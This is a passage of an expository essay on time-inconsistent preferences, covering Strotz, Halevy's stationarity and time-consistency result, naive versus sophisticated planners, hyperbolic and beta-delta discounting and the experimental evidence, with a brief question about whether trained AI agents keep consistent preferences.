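# Dynamic inconsistency and time-consistent choice under uncertainty, in people and in trained AI agents

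## What it means for preferences to be inconsistent over time

An agent is dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent, when it prefers to depart from its plan even though it has learned nothing that the plan did not allow for. Putting off unpleasant work is a familiar example. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine asking people on 1 February whether they would rather do seven hours of a tedious job on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Virtually everyone, they suppose, would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people would put the job off until the 15th and accept the extra hour, although the hours and dates are the same and they have learned nothing new about the job.

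The formal study of the problem goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz described a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and who chooses, at the start, the consumption schedule that looks best to him. Strotz concluded that a consumer who is free to reconsider later will generally not keep to the schedule, even if everything he expected about his future wants and means turns out to be true. The exception is a consumer who discounts all future dates at one constant rate, and Strotz saw no obvious reason why people should do that.

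According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, some patterns of preference can lead people to make a series of decisions that serves their own lasting concerns very badly, even though each decision seemed right when they made it.

### Prospects, decision trees and plans

Strotz left risk out of his analysis because he thought it would clutter the argument. Later theorists included it, so they needed terms to describe both when outcomes occur and how likely they are.

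A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes, their probabilities and their dates. Examples are a certain $100 today and an even chance of $100 next Tuesday, otherwise nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preferences over prospects as the basic material of the field. A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages. Its branches are the actions open to the agent at choice points and the ways some uncertainty may resolve at chance points. After a chance point, the agent learns which possibility occurred. A plan names one action for every choice point the agent may reach.

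Suppose a woman has a ticket for an open-air concert on Saturday. On Monday, given the odds of rain, she wants to go, but she plans to stay at home if Friday's forecast is wet. The forecast is wet, and she stays at home. She has changed her mind about going, but her preferences are not inconsistent, because she followed the plan she made on Monday. She revised her opinion about the weather and kept the same ranking of dry concerts, wet concerts and evenings at home.

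Suppose the forecast is dry, but on Saturday she would rather spend the evening at home. Her plan for a dry forecast was to go to the concert. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent because she now prefers something else, even though she has learned nothing that her plan didn't allow for. If a friend had fallen ill on Saturday morning, which she hadn't considered on Monday, this would again be a case of new information. Her preferences are inconsistent even if she goes to the concert while wishing she could stay home.

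The clause about information is standard. Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control*, likewise defines impulsive choice as a temporary preference for the poorer option without any new information about its value. In practice, it can be hard to tell a change in preferences from the effect of new information. A man who loses interest in concerts after attending a dozen may have changed his tastes, or he may have learned what concerts are like. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, treat it as an open question whether decision theory can accommodate real changes of preference.

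Dynamic inconsistency is also hard to detect from actions alone. An observer who sees the woman at home on a dry Saturday cannot tell whether she abandoned a plan or never had one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that the defining feature of dynamic inconsistency is a mismatch between plan and action, and that a plan nobody carries out does not show up in a record of actions. Investigators therefore ask for the plan beforehand, or look for indirect signs, such as a person paying to restrict her own later options.

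### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

As a shortcut, most experiments on the subject ask people, on a single day, about a reward available immediately and the same reward available later, then infer inconsistency over time from the difference between their answers. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) uses just three questions to show the assumptions behind this shortcut.

| Question | When the person answers | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
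|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | today | $100 today | $105 in one week |
| Advance | today | $100 in four weeks | $105 in five weeks |
| Follow-up | four weeks from now | $100 on that day | $105 one week later |

A person with stationary preferences gives the same answer to Immediate and Advance, because delaying both rewards equally does not change her choice if she answers both questions at the same time. A person with time-invariant preferences gives the same answer to Immediate and Follow-up, which are the same question asked on two dates. A time-consistent person gives the same answer to Advance and Follow-up, which offer the same payments on the same days and differ only in when she judges them. Time consistency is what matters for keeping to plans, and the usual shortcut of comparing Immediate with Advance does not test it.

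Any two of the properties imply the third. For example, if Immediate gets the same answer as both Advance and Follow-up, then Advance and Follow-up must get the same answer as each other.

Halevy's general proof has the same shape. Take two dates of judgement, *s* and *r*, and an agent who at *s* is indifferent between receiving *x* after a delay of *a* and receiving *y* after a delay of *b*, that is, between *x* on date *s + a* and *y* on date *s + b*. The three properties each carry this indifference somewhere else:

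- Stationarity: at *s*, the agent is also indifferent between *x* on *r + a* and *y* on *r + b*.
- Time invariance: at *r*, the agent is indifferent between *x* on *r + a* and *y* on *r + b*.
- Time consistency: at *r*, the agent is indifferent between *x* on *s + a* and *y* on *s + b*.

Each condition holds in both directions and for all amounts, dates and delays. Any two of them imply the third. To see this, let the agent at *s* be indifferent between *x* on *s + a* and *y* on *s + b*. If time invariance holds, the agent at *r* is indifferent between *x* on *r + a* and *y* on *r + b*. If stationarity also holds, both payments can be shifted by the same interval, so the agent at *r* is also indifferent between *x* on *s + a* and *y* on *s + b*, which gives time consistency. If time invariance holds with time consistency instead, the agent at *s* is also indifferent between *x* on *r + a*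 and *y* on *r + b*, which gives stationarity. Finally, if stationarity and time consistency hold, the agent at *r* is indifferent between the original payments by time consistency, and therefore between *x* on *r + a* and *y* on *r + b* by stationarity, which gives time invariance.

So the shortcut is sound only for people whose preferences are time-invariant, and that assumption usually goes unstated. Ainslie, for instance, defines impulsiveness as a violation of stationarity and then treats it as the same thing as dynamic inconsistency. Strotz had already described a case in which someone violates stationarity but is dynamically consistent. The value he puts on champagne next 26 September may depend on how far off the day is, or on its being his birthday. If it depends only on the birthday, the weight he gives to that day does not change as it approaches, and he will keep to his plan for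 it. But his preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, since in late August he values champagne a month away more than he does in late September.

The opposite case is more troublesome for experimenters. Someone may give the same answer to Immediate and Advance today but grow less patient over the following month. She shows no sign of inconsistency on the day of the test but later departs from her plan.

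Halevy put the three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia and found many people of both kinds. He varied the delayed payment from $99 to $110 and recorded the amount at which each student became willing to wait. Of the 117 students in his main analysis, 56 were time-consistent, and 15 of those were not stationary. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 were stationary. A test given on a single day would have misclassified both groups, counting the 25 as consistent and the 15 as inconsistent. In a second version of the experiment, with 59 students and different incentives, many students were again stationary and inconsistent, but only 3 were consistent without being stationary.

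The exact shares depend on how small differences are treated and which students are included. Ignoring differences of a single dollar raises the time-consistent share in the main experiment from 48 to 60 per cent. Some students may also have been short of cash on one of the two dates. Twenty-five took every immediate payment on at least one list, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. If a student had not foreseen the shortage, it was new information, and her change of answer does not count as inconsistency under the strict definition. Without those 25 students, the consistent share is 55 per cent, and many of the remaining students were still stationary and inconsistent.

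Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* raises a more basic objection. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want one today. You also know that you will have wine in nine days, so you would rather have none in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but they are time-consistent, because when the tenth day comes you will still prefer to go without. By Halevy's result, they must then violate time invariance, and they do, because a glass of wine "today" appeals to you now and will not appeal to you then. But your tastes have not changed in any ordinary sense, since on both dates you want wine when you have not just had some.

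Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions implicitly assume separability across time, meaning that the value of an outcome on one day does not depend on what comes before or after it. Halevy says in a footnote that he imposes no such restriction. The proof is still valid, since it follows from the definitions alone, but time invariance can no longer be read as "the agent's tastes stay the same". The difference is probably small for single sums of money. But the value of a meal or a holiday depends on what comes before and after it, so an apparent reversal may only reflect those surroundings, and one has to compare whole sequences, including the past, before calling the agent inconsistent.

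### Where the inconsistency comes from

*Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) groups changes in preferences over time by whether they affect the weight given to the present, the trade-off between goods, or the trade-off between risky prospects. A slightly broader grouping fits the theories philosophers and economists have developed since Strotz.

One source of inconsistency is how an agent weighs delay. A reward's value rises faster as it gets closer, so a reward available soon can overtake a better one that comes later. Another source is how an agent treats risk or unknown probabilities. It may decide in advance which gambles it would accept, then rank the remaining gambles differently once some of the uncertainty has resolved. The last source is a change in tastes, as when a person gets used to a comfort and finds it harder to give up than she had expected.

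### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

How an agent with inconsistent preferences acts depends on whether it foresees its own reversals and whether it gives in to them. A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best at each moment, without considering that it may later want to change it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out even if it later prefers another.

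O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example that distinguishes the three. You have a coupon to see one film on one of the next four Saturdays, and you can't afford to pay for another. The cinema is showing a mediocre film this week, a good one next week, a great one the week after and the best one last, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. You are present-biased, so you give full weight to whatever you can enjoy today and half weight to anything later, however much later it is. Films that have already been shown no longer count.

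| Judged on | Mediocre (3) | Good (5) | Great (8) | Best (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

Until the third Saturday, the best film ranks above the great one. On the third Saturday the great film is available immediately, so it counts for 8 while the best film counts for 6.5, and the ranking reverses. Only the passing of two weeks has caused this. The halving rule never changes, so these preferences are time-invariant. But they are not stationary, so by Halevy's result they cannot be time-consistent.

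On the first Saturday, the naive agent values the best film at 6.5, the highest value in the first row, so it decides to wait for it. On the second, it still values the best film at 6.5 and going now at only 5, so it waits again. On the third, it finds that it would rather go now, so it sees the great film, worth 8, instead of waiting for the best one.

The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. It knows that on the third Saturday it would give in and see the great film instead of waiting for the best one. On the second Saturday, it would therefore be choosing between the good film now, valued at 5, and the great film a week later, valued at 4, and it would see the good film. On the first Saturday, then, the choice is between the mediocre film at 3 and the good film at 2.5, so it sees the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to the unravelling of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's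 dilemma with a known last round, because knowing that it would give in at the end leads the agent to give in at each earlier step, back to the first.

On the first Saturday, the resolute agent has the same preferences as the naive one and forms the same plan, to wait for the best film. On the third Saturday it is just as tempted by the great film, but it keeps to its plan and collects the 13 on the fourth. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to keep to the plan when the agent would now prefer to see the great film.

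O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive and sophisticated agents with a third type, which has no present bias. They don't include a resolute agent. Like the resolute agent, the third type goes on the fourth Saturday, but only because 13 is the highest number. Another of their examples separates the two. In it, you can see every film except one, which you must miss to write a report for work. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever you write it, so the table now shows costs, and lower numbers are better.

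The agent without present bias writes on the first Saturday and misses only the mediocre film. The naive agent keeps expecting to write the following week, puts it off three times and misses the best film. The sophisticated agent writes on the second Saturday because it foresees that if it waited any longer, it would delay until the last. The resolute agent also writes on the second Saturday, following the plan it made on the first, when missing the good film counted as a loss of 2.5 and missing the mediocre one as a loss of 3. Present bias shaped that plan, and sticking to it doesn't correct the bias. If the agent had planned a week earlier, when the losses on all four Saturdays were still halved, it would have written on the first.

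Foresight helps the sophisticated agent avoid the naive agent's losses in the report problem, but it leads to a worse outcome in the cinema problem. O'Donoghue and Rabin attribute the difference to timing. Foresight helps against procrastination when the unpleasant part comes first, but it can make things worse when the reward comes first. A sophisticated agent would therefore like to bind itself, and on the first Saturday it would commit to the great film or the best one if it could. Strotz took the motto of his paper from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. He thought that a rational person who cannot bind himself should treat his own future disobedience as another constraint, like a budget.

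Real people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated, and behavior does not change smoothly between the two. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, works through the report problem for an agent that counts later costs at one half but believes it will count them at some higher fraction in future. If it expects that fraction to be 0.625 or more, it writes on the last Saturday, as the fully naive agent does. If it expects less than about 0.615, it writes on the second, as the sophisticated agent does. If it expects a fraction between these values, it writes on the first Saturday, because it predicts that it would otherwise skip the second and write on the third, and it would rather write now than miss the great film.

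### The question about trained agents

These definitions can apply to computer programs as well as people. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote naive and sophisticated agents as short programs in order to infer what people value from what they do. The two programs have the same preferences and discounting, and differ only in how they simulate their own next choice. The naive program keeps counting delay from the present, while the sophisticated program resets the delay to zero, as it will be when the time to choose comes. In a small simulated town, the naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

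The exercise also shows that the same behaviour can support different conclusions about an agent's preferences. In another case, an agent eats at the doughnut chain on two occasions out of three. A model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, while a model that does not allow for it implies that the agent prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues knew which agent was which because they had written the programs. The designers of a trained agent, such as a language model or a system that has learned from rewards, choose an objective, and training produces the behaviour. They cannot simply look up how the agent weighs delay, how it treats risk, or whether it foresees its own later choices. This leaves open whether the agent's rankings of prospects stay fixed as time passes and uncertainty resolves.

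## Hyperbolic discounting and the evidence for preference reversals

The best-known explanation of why people abandon their plans is that they discount near delays more steeply than distant ones. An extra day's wait matters much more when a reward could come today than when it is a month away. Someone looking a month ahead will therefore choose the larger of two rewards even if it comes a day later. Once the month has passed, the extra day feels long enough that she takes the smaller reward instead.

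The mathematics behind this explanation is sound, but it is less certain that people have discount curves of the required shape, or that these curves cause their preferences to reverse.

### Why only a constant discount rate keeps plans stable

Strotz derived the central result for a consumer with a fixed stock to use up. At date *τ*, the consumer weights the utility of consumption at each date *t* by *λ(t − τ)* and adds up the results. The weight depends only on how far the date is from the present, and consumption today has a weight of 1.

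The best plan at date 0 makes *λ(t) × u′(t)* equal at all dates, where *u′(t)* is the extra utility from a little more consumption at *t*. If this product were higher at one date than at another, the consumer could do better by moving some consumption to the date with the higher product. When he reconsiders at date *τ*, his weight on date *t* is now *λ(t − τ)*, so the best plan for the remaining dates makes *λ(t − τ) × u′(t)* equal across them.

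He confirms his old plan only if both products are constant along it. Dividing one by the other shows that the old and new weights must keep a fixed ratio *c*:

*λ(t) = c × λ(t − τ)*, for every date *t* from *τ* onwards.

Setting *t = τ* gives *c = λ(τ)*, because *λ(0) = 1*. So *λ(t) = λ(τ) × λ(t − τ)*: the weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for the two shorter delays that make it up. If this holds for every *τ*, and the weight changes smoothly with delay, then *λ(t) = δᵗ* for some constant *δ*, which is exponential discounting.

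Conversely, exponential discounting keeps choices consistent over time. Moving the present forward by *τ* divides the weight of every remaining date by the same number, *δ* to the power *τ*, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. Strotz gives the example of a consumer who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958. If the relative importance of the two years is the same in 1957 as in 1956, he makes the same decision again.

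Strotz extended the result to several goods, to utility that depends on past consumption, and to complicated budget constraints. The result holds only if the present date affects the problem just by shifting the weights and fixing what the consumer has already used up. It does not cover weights that depend on the calendar date or the agent's age, which can be consistent without being exponential.

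Inferring hyperbolic discounting from a preference reversal also assumes that people apply the same discount weights to rewards of every size. Suppose a person's valuation of $100 falls by 12 per cent for each day of delay, and her valuation of $110 falls by 10 per cent. She prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $99 to her now. A day earlier she preferred the $110, which she valued at $89.10, to the $100, which she valued at $88. Her preference reverses even though each reward loses value at a constant rate, so a reversal does not prove that discounting is hyperbolic.

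Strotz supposed that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach many of them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. His evidence came from everyday life, not experiments. People resolve to start saving next month, and used-car dealers attract buyers by asking for no down payment and no other payments for two months. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of army life but preferred to start it later.

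### Hyperbolic and beta-delta curves

Psychologists and economists have each settled on a formula for the steep early part of the curve. If *r* is the size of a reward and *t* the delay, the three main formulas for its present value are:

- Exponential: *r × δᵗ*. Each period of delay removes the same share of the value.
- Hyperbolic: *r / (1 + kt)*. The share removed by one more period falls as the delay grows, and a larger *k* means steeper discounting.
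- Beta-delta, or quasi-hyperbolic: *r* if the reward is immediate, and *β × δᵗ × r* if it is not. Every delayed reward takes the same extra reduction *β*, and beyond that the discounting is exponential.

The hyperbolic discount curve came from research on animal learning. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein had found that animals divide their effort between two sources of food in proportion to the size and frequency of the rewards, and in inverse proportion to the delay. His student George Ainslie pointed out that if value is inversely proportional to delay, a plot of value against delay is a hyperbola, and that an animal that prefers a small early reward can switch to a larger late one when the same delay is added to both.

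Suppose a person values a reward of *r* dollars, delayed by *t* days, at *r / (1 + 0.2t)*, and can choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. The table shows her values for both options as the dates approach, next to those of a beta-delta discounter with *β* = 0.9 and *δ* = 1.

| Judged on | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 | Beta-delta: $100 | Beta-delta: $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | 90 | 99 |
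| Day 20 | 33.33 | 34.38 | 90 | 99 |
| Day 25 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 90 | 99 |
| Day 28 | 71.43 | 68.75 | 90 | 99 |
| Day 30 | 100.00 | 91.67 | 100 | 99 |

On day 0 the hyperbolic discounter prefers the $110. With *d* days left until the earlier payment, she is indifferent when 100 / (1 + 0.2*d*) equals 110 / (1.2 + 0.2*d*), which gives *d* = 5. Once the earlier payment is less than five days away, she prefers the $100. The extra day's wait reduces the later payment's value to her by under 3 per cent when she judges from day 0, and by nearly 17 per cent when the $100 is available at once. The later payment is only 10 per cent larger, which is enough to offset the first reduction but not the second.

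An exponential discounter never changes her mind about these two payments. She always prefers the $110 if *δ* is above 100/110 (about 0.91) and always prefers the $100 if it is below.

The beta-delta discounter also switches, but only on day 30, when the $100 becomes immediate. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, describes this as the main difference between the formulas. Hyperbolic discounters can switch while both rewards are still in the future, but beta-delta discounters switch only when one is available now.

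The beta-delta formula became standard in economics after *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) used it to study saving. In the paper's model, a consumer can hold part of her wealth in an asset that she must decide to sell one period before she receives the money, which limits her impulse spending. The model predicts that consumption follows income closely. It also suggests that financial innovation may have lowered American savings rates by making such assets easier to sell.

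Ainslie thinks economists chose the formula more for its mathematical convenience than for its fit with behaviour. It is easy to work with because it is exponential except at the present moment.

### From pigeons to people

In Ainslie's best-known pigeon experiment, published in 1974, the birds could peck a key to get a small amount of food at once, or refrain and get a larger amount a few seconds later. Most of them pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. But three of the ten learned to peck a different key earlier in the trial when doing so removed the small reward option. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) later showed the preference reversal directly, by lengthening the delay before both rewards until the pigeons switched from the smaller to the larger.

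Ainslie also gave people hypothetical choices in a study with Varda Haendel. Many preferred $50 now to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Others preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine, but did not prefer $50 in twelve months to $100 in eighteen. The beta-delta formula has trouble explaining this second reversal because neither reward was immediate in either choice, so *β* applied equally to both and could not have changed the ranking.

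In a study by Richard Thaler (1981), people regarded $15 now as equal to $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. These answers imply annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent, so the rate falls as the delay grows. A simple hyperbola does not fit the answers very well either, because the *k* needed to match them falls from 0.33 a month for the shortest delay to 0.16 for the longest. This is perhaps because the amounts rise with the delays, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

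The case for hyperbolic discounting is strong. A formula with one free parameter, *k*, describes the choices of both pigeons waiting for seconds and people waiting for years. Fitted to people's choices, it often accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation, usually more than an exponential curve does. People with a high *k* are also more likely to smoke, use drugs or gamble heavily. The formula explains why they might sincerely plan to stop and then fail to. A high but constant discount rate could explain short-sighted choices, but not why people abandon their plans or regret a choice before they make it.

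Most of this evidence comes from single sittings, though. The pigeons chose repeatedly, but Thaler's and Ainslie's human subjects answered all the questions at about the same time. Their answers showed that their preferences were not stationary. By Halevy's result, that implies broken plans only if preferences are also time-invariant.

### Asking the same people again

A more direct test is to ask people for a plan and then ask them again when the date arrives. Halevy ran this test on students over four weeks, and about half of those who chose inconsistently had stationary preferences on the first day. A non-exponential discount curve that stays the same over time would make people both non-stationary and inconsistent, so it cannot explain these students' choices. Halevy concluded that his results challenge the view that present bias is the main source of inconsistent choices.

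His design shows how difficult it is to pay people properly for two answers to the same question. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the student's first or second answer would count. A cautious student might have repeated her first answer to avoid a gamble between two different payments, which would have made her look more consistent than she was. In a second version, Halevy told students only that there would be another part five weeks later, and paid them according to what they chose then. This removed the reason to hedge, but students gave their first answers without knowing they could revise them.

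Money causes a further problem, since people do not consume it on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can take the larger, later payment and still buy what she wants today. Her choice may then reflect the interest rate available to her more than her impatience. Immediate payments may also seem safer and less trouble to collect than promised ones, and Cheung warns that this can make people look more present-biased than they are.

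Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, avoided these problems by using effort instead of money. They asked people to divide tedious tasks between two dates, and asked them again when the first date arrived. In a companion experiment, people divided money between dates in the same way. Participants showed very little time inconsistency over money but considerably more over work, where they tended to put off tasks they had planned to do. This is good evidence for present bias, because people can't borrow finished work as they can money, and the participants revised actual plans.

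A meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of *β* from 28 articles that used this method of dividing a budget between dates. On average the estimates showed present bias, but they varied widely between studies. The type of reward explained more of this variation than any other factor examined, and people showed less present bias for money than for other rewards. There was also some sign that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

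Researchers have to record people's first plans themselves, because people's memories of those plans may be biased. According to a press release from BlueSky Education, Bakó, Ertl and Kiss asked participants to choose between the equivalent of €25 in two weeks and increasing sums in four weeks. On a second visit, the researchers also offered an immediate reward, and on a third they asked participants to recall their earlier decisions. Participants with present bias remembered less accurately and recalled being more patient than they had been. If this is common, it may help explain why people remain naive about their own impatience, since someone who remembers waiting has little reason to expect to give in next time.

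### Predicting where a reversal will happen

If a person's discount curve causes her preference reversals, measuring the curve should let researchers predict when they will happen. Glautier and colleagues (2022) tried to do this in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a registered report, which means they committed to their method and analysis before collecting data.

The researchers first estimated each participant's discount rates for £820 and £1,000, using hypothetical choices with delays of one week to two years. They estimated the rates separately because people usually discount larger sums less steeply. They then used these rates to calculate the delays in two questions for each person. In one, the participant chose between £820 after some delay and £1,000 after a longer one. In the other, both payments came earlier by the same interval, so the £820 was available immediately.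 If the calculations were right, the participant would choose the £1,000 in the first question and the £820 in the second.

Very few of the 107 participants reversed their preference. Most chose the £820 both times. The formulas did well in the easier cases, where they predicted that people would take the larger sum in both questions or the smaller sum in both, and failed only where they predicted a reversal.

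The failure is stronger evidence that the formulas are imprecise than that reversals don't exist. As the delay to the £1,000 grew, participants went from choosing it in both questions to choosing it in neither. Reversals may have occurred at delays in between that the experiment did not test. Glautier and colleagues had estimated the rates from delays that averaged 4.3 months and tested them on delays averaging 54.4 months, so a small error in the shape of the curve could have put the predicted reversal in the wrong place. They also asked both questions on the same day, so they tested stationarity rather than whether people keep to plans.

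Their comparison of the two formulas has no clear winner. The hyperbola predicted the later choices better for all but 32 participants. When the researchers fitted the models to all the data together, an exponential curve with a single discount rate did best by a very wide margin. But a single-rate hyperbola was the best model for 42 individual participants, compared with 36 for the single-rate exponential. The sample was also selective. Of the 282 people who finished the first stage, the researchers excluded 89 whose answers did not fall steadily with delay. They excluded another 84 who did not discount the smaller sum more steeply, because the exponential model could not predict a reversal for them.

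Earlier tests had similar results. Glautier and colleagues report that when Kable and Glimcher (2010) looked only at choices where the hyperbolic formula predicted a reversal, most participants did not change their preference. Those who did were as likely to switch towards the larger reward as towards the smaller. Group averages have matched the formula's predictions better. In a study by Pope and colleagues (2019), smokers had higher values of *k* than non-smokers and needed a longer delay before both rewards to choose the larger one.

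Part of the difficulty may be that people do not have a single discount rate. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2021), in *Preference reversals between intertemporal choice and pricing*, asked 38 people to choose between delayed payments in 88 pairs, and separately asked how much they would pay for each payment on its own. People chose the larger, later payment about 32 per cent of the time, but put the higher price on it 54 per cent of the time. The discount rate *k* fitted to the choices was more than a thousand times the rate fitted to the prices, although the estimate from prices was very imprecise.

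This is a different kind of preference reversal because it depends on the form of the question, not on the passage of time. It is still a problem for anyone who measures a curve with one kind of question and uses it to predict answers to another.

### Uncertainty about whether the reward will survive

A person may discount a promised reward because it could be lost before it arrives. The payer might go bankrupt, or a rival might eat the food. If the risk of loss is constant and known, discounting is exponential. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if the risk is constant but unknown, discounting can be hyperbolic.

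Let *h* be the hazard rate, meaning the chance per day, over a very short interval, that a surviving reward disappears. If *h* is known, the probability that the reward lasts until day *t* is *e*^(−*ht*). Suppose instead that the person does not know *h*, and that her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, whose density is (1/*k*) × *e*^(−*h*/*k*). To find the probability that the reward survives, she averages over all the possible hazard rates:

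∫₀^∞ (1/*k*) *e*^(−*h*/*k*) *e*^(−*ht*) d*h* = (1/*k*) / (1/*k* + *t*) = 1 / (1 + *kt*)

A person who doesn't know a reward's hazard rate, the chance per day of losing it, may discount it hyperbolically even if they don't value rewards less just for being in the future. High hazard rates account for most of the early losses. If the reward is still there after a month, its hazard rate is probably low, so waiting one more day adds little risk.

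But she need not reverse her preferences. If the reward has survived until day *τ*, she has learned something about *h*. By Bayes' rule, her new beliefs are again an exponential distribution, now with a mean of *k* / (1 + *kτ*). The probability that the reward lasts from day *τ* to a later day *t* is therefore:

(1 + *kτ*) / (1 + *kt*)

Compared with her original formula, this one multiplies the value of every future reward by the same factor, 1 + *kτ*, so their ranking doesn't change. In the example with *k* = 0.2, her mean hazard starts at 0.2 a day and falls to about 0.029 after thirty days without a loss. The $110 due the next day is now worth 110 × 7 / 7.2, or $106.94, more than the $100 she could take at once, so she waits, as she had planned on day 0.

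If someone had offered her a choice on day 0 between $100 immediately and $110 a day later, she would have taken the $100, because she then valued the $110 at only $91.67. An experimenter who asked all his questions that day would conclude that she was present-biased and that she would break her plan. In Halevy's terms, her preferences are time-consistent but not stationary, and they are not time-invariant because her beliefs change. Some students in his experiment showed the same pattern, and he suggests implicit risk as one explanation.

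Unknown hazards can therefore explain why people give hyperbolic answers on a single day, but not why a person who updates correctly would abandon her plan. A person would abandon it if she failed to update and instead applied the original curve afresh each day. An animal that had inherited the curve and could not adjust it would do the same. Uncertainty about survival also does not account for the students in Halevy's experiment who were stationary but inconsistent.

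### The difficulty of valuing a delayed payment

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from mistakes. To say what $50 in a year is worth today, a person with a constant discount rate has to apply that rate repeatedly. Most people cannot do this in their heads, so they approximate. If they start from a middling value and do not adjust it enough for the length of the delay, they discount short delays too much and long ones too little. Their answers then look hyperbolic even if their underlying discount rate is constant.

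To test this, the researchers designed problems with the same arithmetic but no delay. They asked 500 people to value, for example, an immediate payment of $50 reduced by 4 per cent twelve times in succession. The correct answer is $30.64, and neither impatience nor distrust of the experimenter is a reason to give a different one. The same people also valued ordinary delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and the researchers randomised which set of problems came first.

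As predicted, people undervalued money that shrank once or twice and overvalued money that shrank many times. When the researchers converted the answers into annual discount rates, the rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for each extra "year" of shrinking, compared with 5.6 points for each extra year of real delay. By this measure, the problems without delay reproduced 86 per cent of the decline. People's answers to the two kinds of problem were also correlated, at 0.34.

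In a separate experiment, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the questions. When people were fully certain and gave the same answer both times, discount rates fell only about a tenth as much as in the other decisions. Another 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers they could actually receive, and again those who were uncertain looked more hyperbolic. The real vouchers matter because the choices about delayed money, unlike those about shrinking money, were hypothetical.

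The researchers also made the questions harder by replacing some amounts and dates with arithmetic problems and giving participants 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from about 22 to 35 per cent, and the hyperbolic pattern became stronger. Since they added the arithmetic and the time limit together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Another finding is a problem for every fixed discount curve, including the hyperbola. If the value of a reward depends only on its delay from today, discounting over eight months must equal discounting over the first four months combined with discounting over the next four. When the researchers split the period in two, participants discounted delayed money by about 8 percentage points a year more, and shrinking money by about 10 more. People who were certain of their answers showed little or none of this effect.

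The results differ for the preference reversal itself, which researchers test by adding the same delay to both payments and seeing whether people become more patient. They did with real delays, and the implied annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points, but it rose by about 4 points with shrinking money. The effect was no stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or when the arithmetic was harder. Enke and colleagues attribute this to the interval between the two payments being the same in both questions. Someone who misjudges the interval will do so equally each time, and so has no reason to switch.

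Complexity therefore seems to explain much of the shape of the curve for money, but not the reversals. This suggests that many studies have overestimated present bias by inferring it from that shape. Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta formula to the shrinking payments, where the true *β* was 1, and estimated it at 0.85. For delayed payments, the average estimate from the whole curve was 0.83, but adding an equal delay to both payments gave estimates of 0.95 and 0.96.

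A *β* of 0.95 is a small bias. If a person with this *β* does not otherwise discount a day's wait, she will switch to an immediate payment only when the later one is less than about 5.3 per cent larger. She would wait for the $110 in the earlier example. But these estimates come from hypothetical choices about money that each person made on a single day, and people who rescheduled work in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues showed a stronger bias. Enke and colleagues suspect that complexity also affects choices about consumption, but they did not test this.

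## Temptation as a preference over sets of options

In the discounting explanations, a person ranks two options one way in advance and the other way when the time comes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, argue that a person may avoid temptation even if her ranking never changes. In their example, a woman deciding in the morning where to have lunch prefers a vegetarian meal but will crave a hamburger at midday. If she chooses a vegetarian restaurant, Strotz's explanation is that she would otherwise order the burger, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's is that she may just dislike having to turn one down, even if she always manages it.

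One model of temptation describes a person by her preference over menus, where a menu is any set of options from which she will later choose. She picks a menu in the morning and an item from it at lunchtime. Her preference covers what is on offer as well as what she eats, so it can stay the same all day. This gives her a reason to limit her options without being dynamically inconsistent.

### Set betweenness and the cost of self-control

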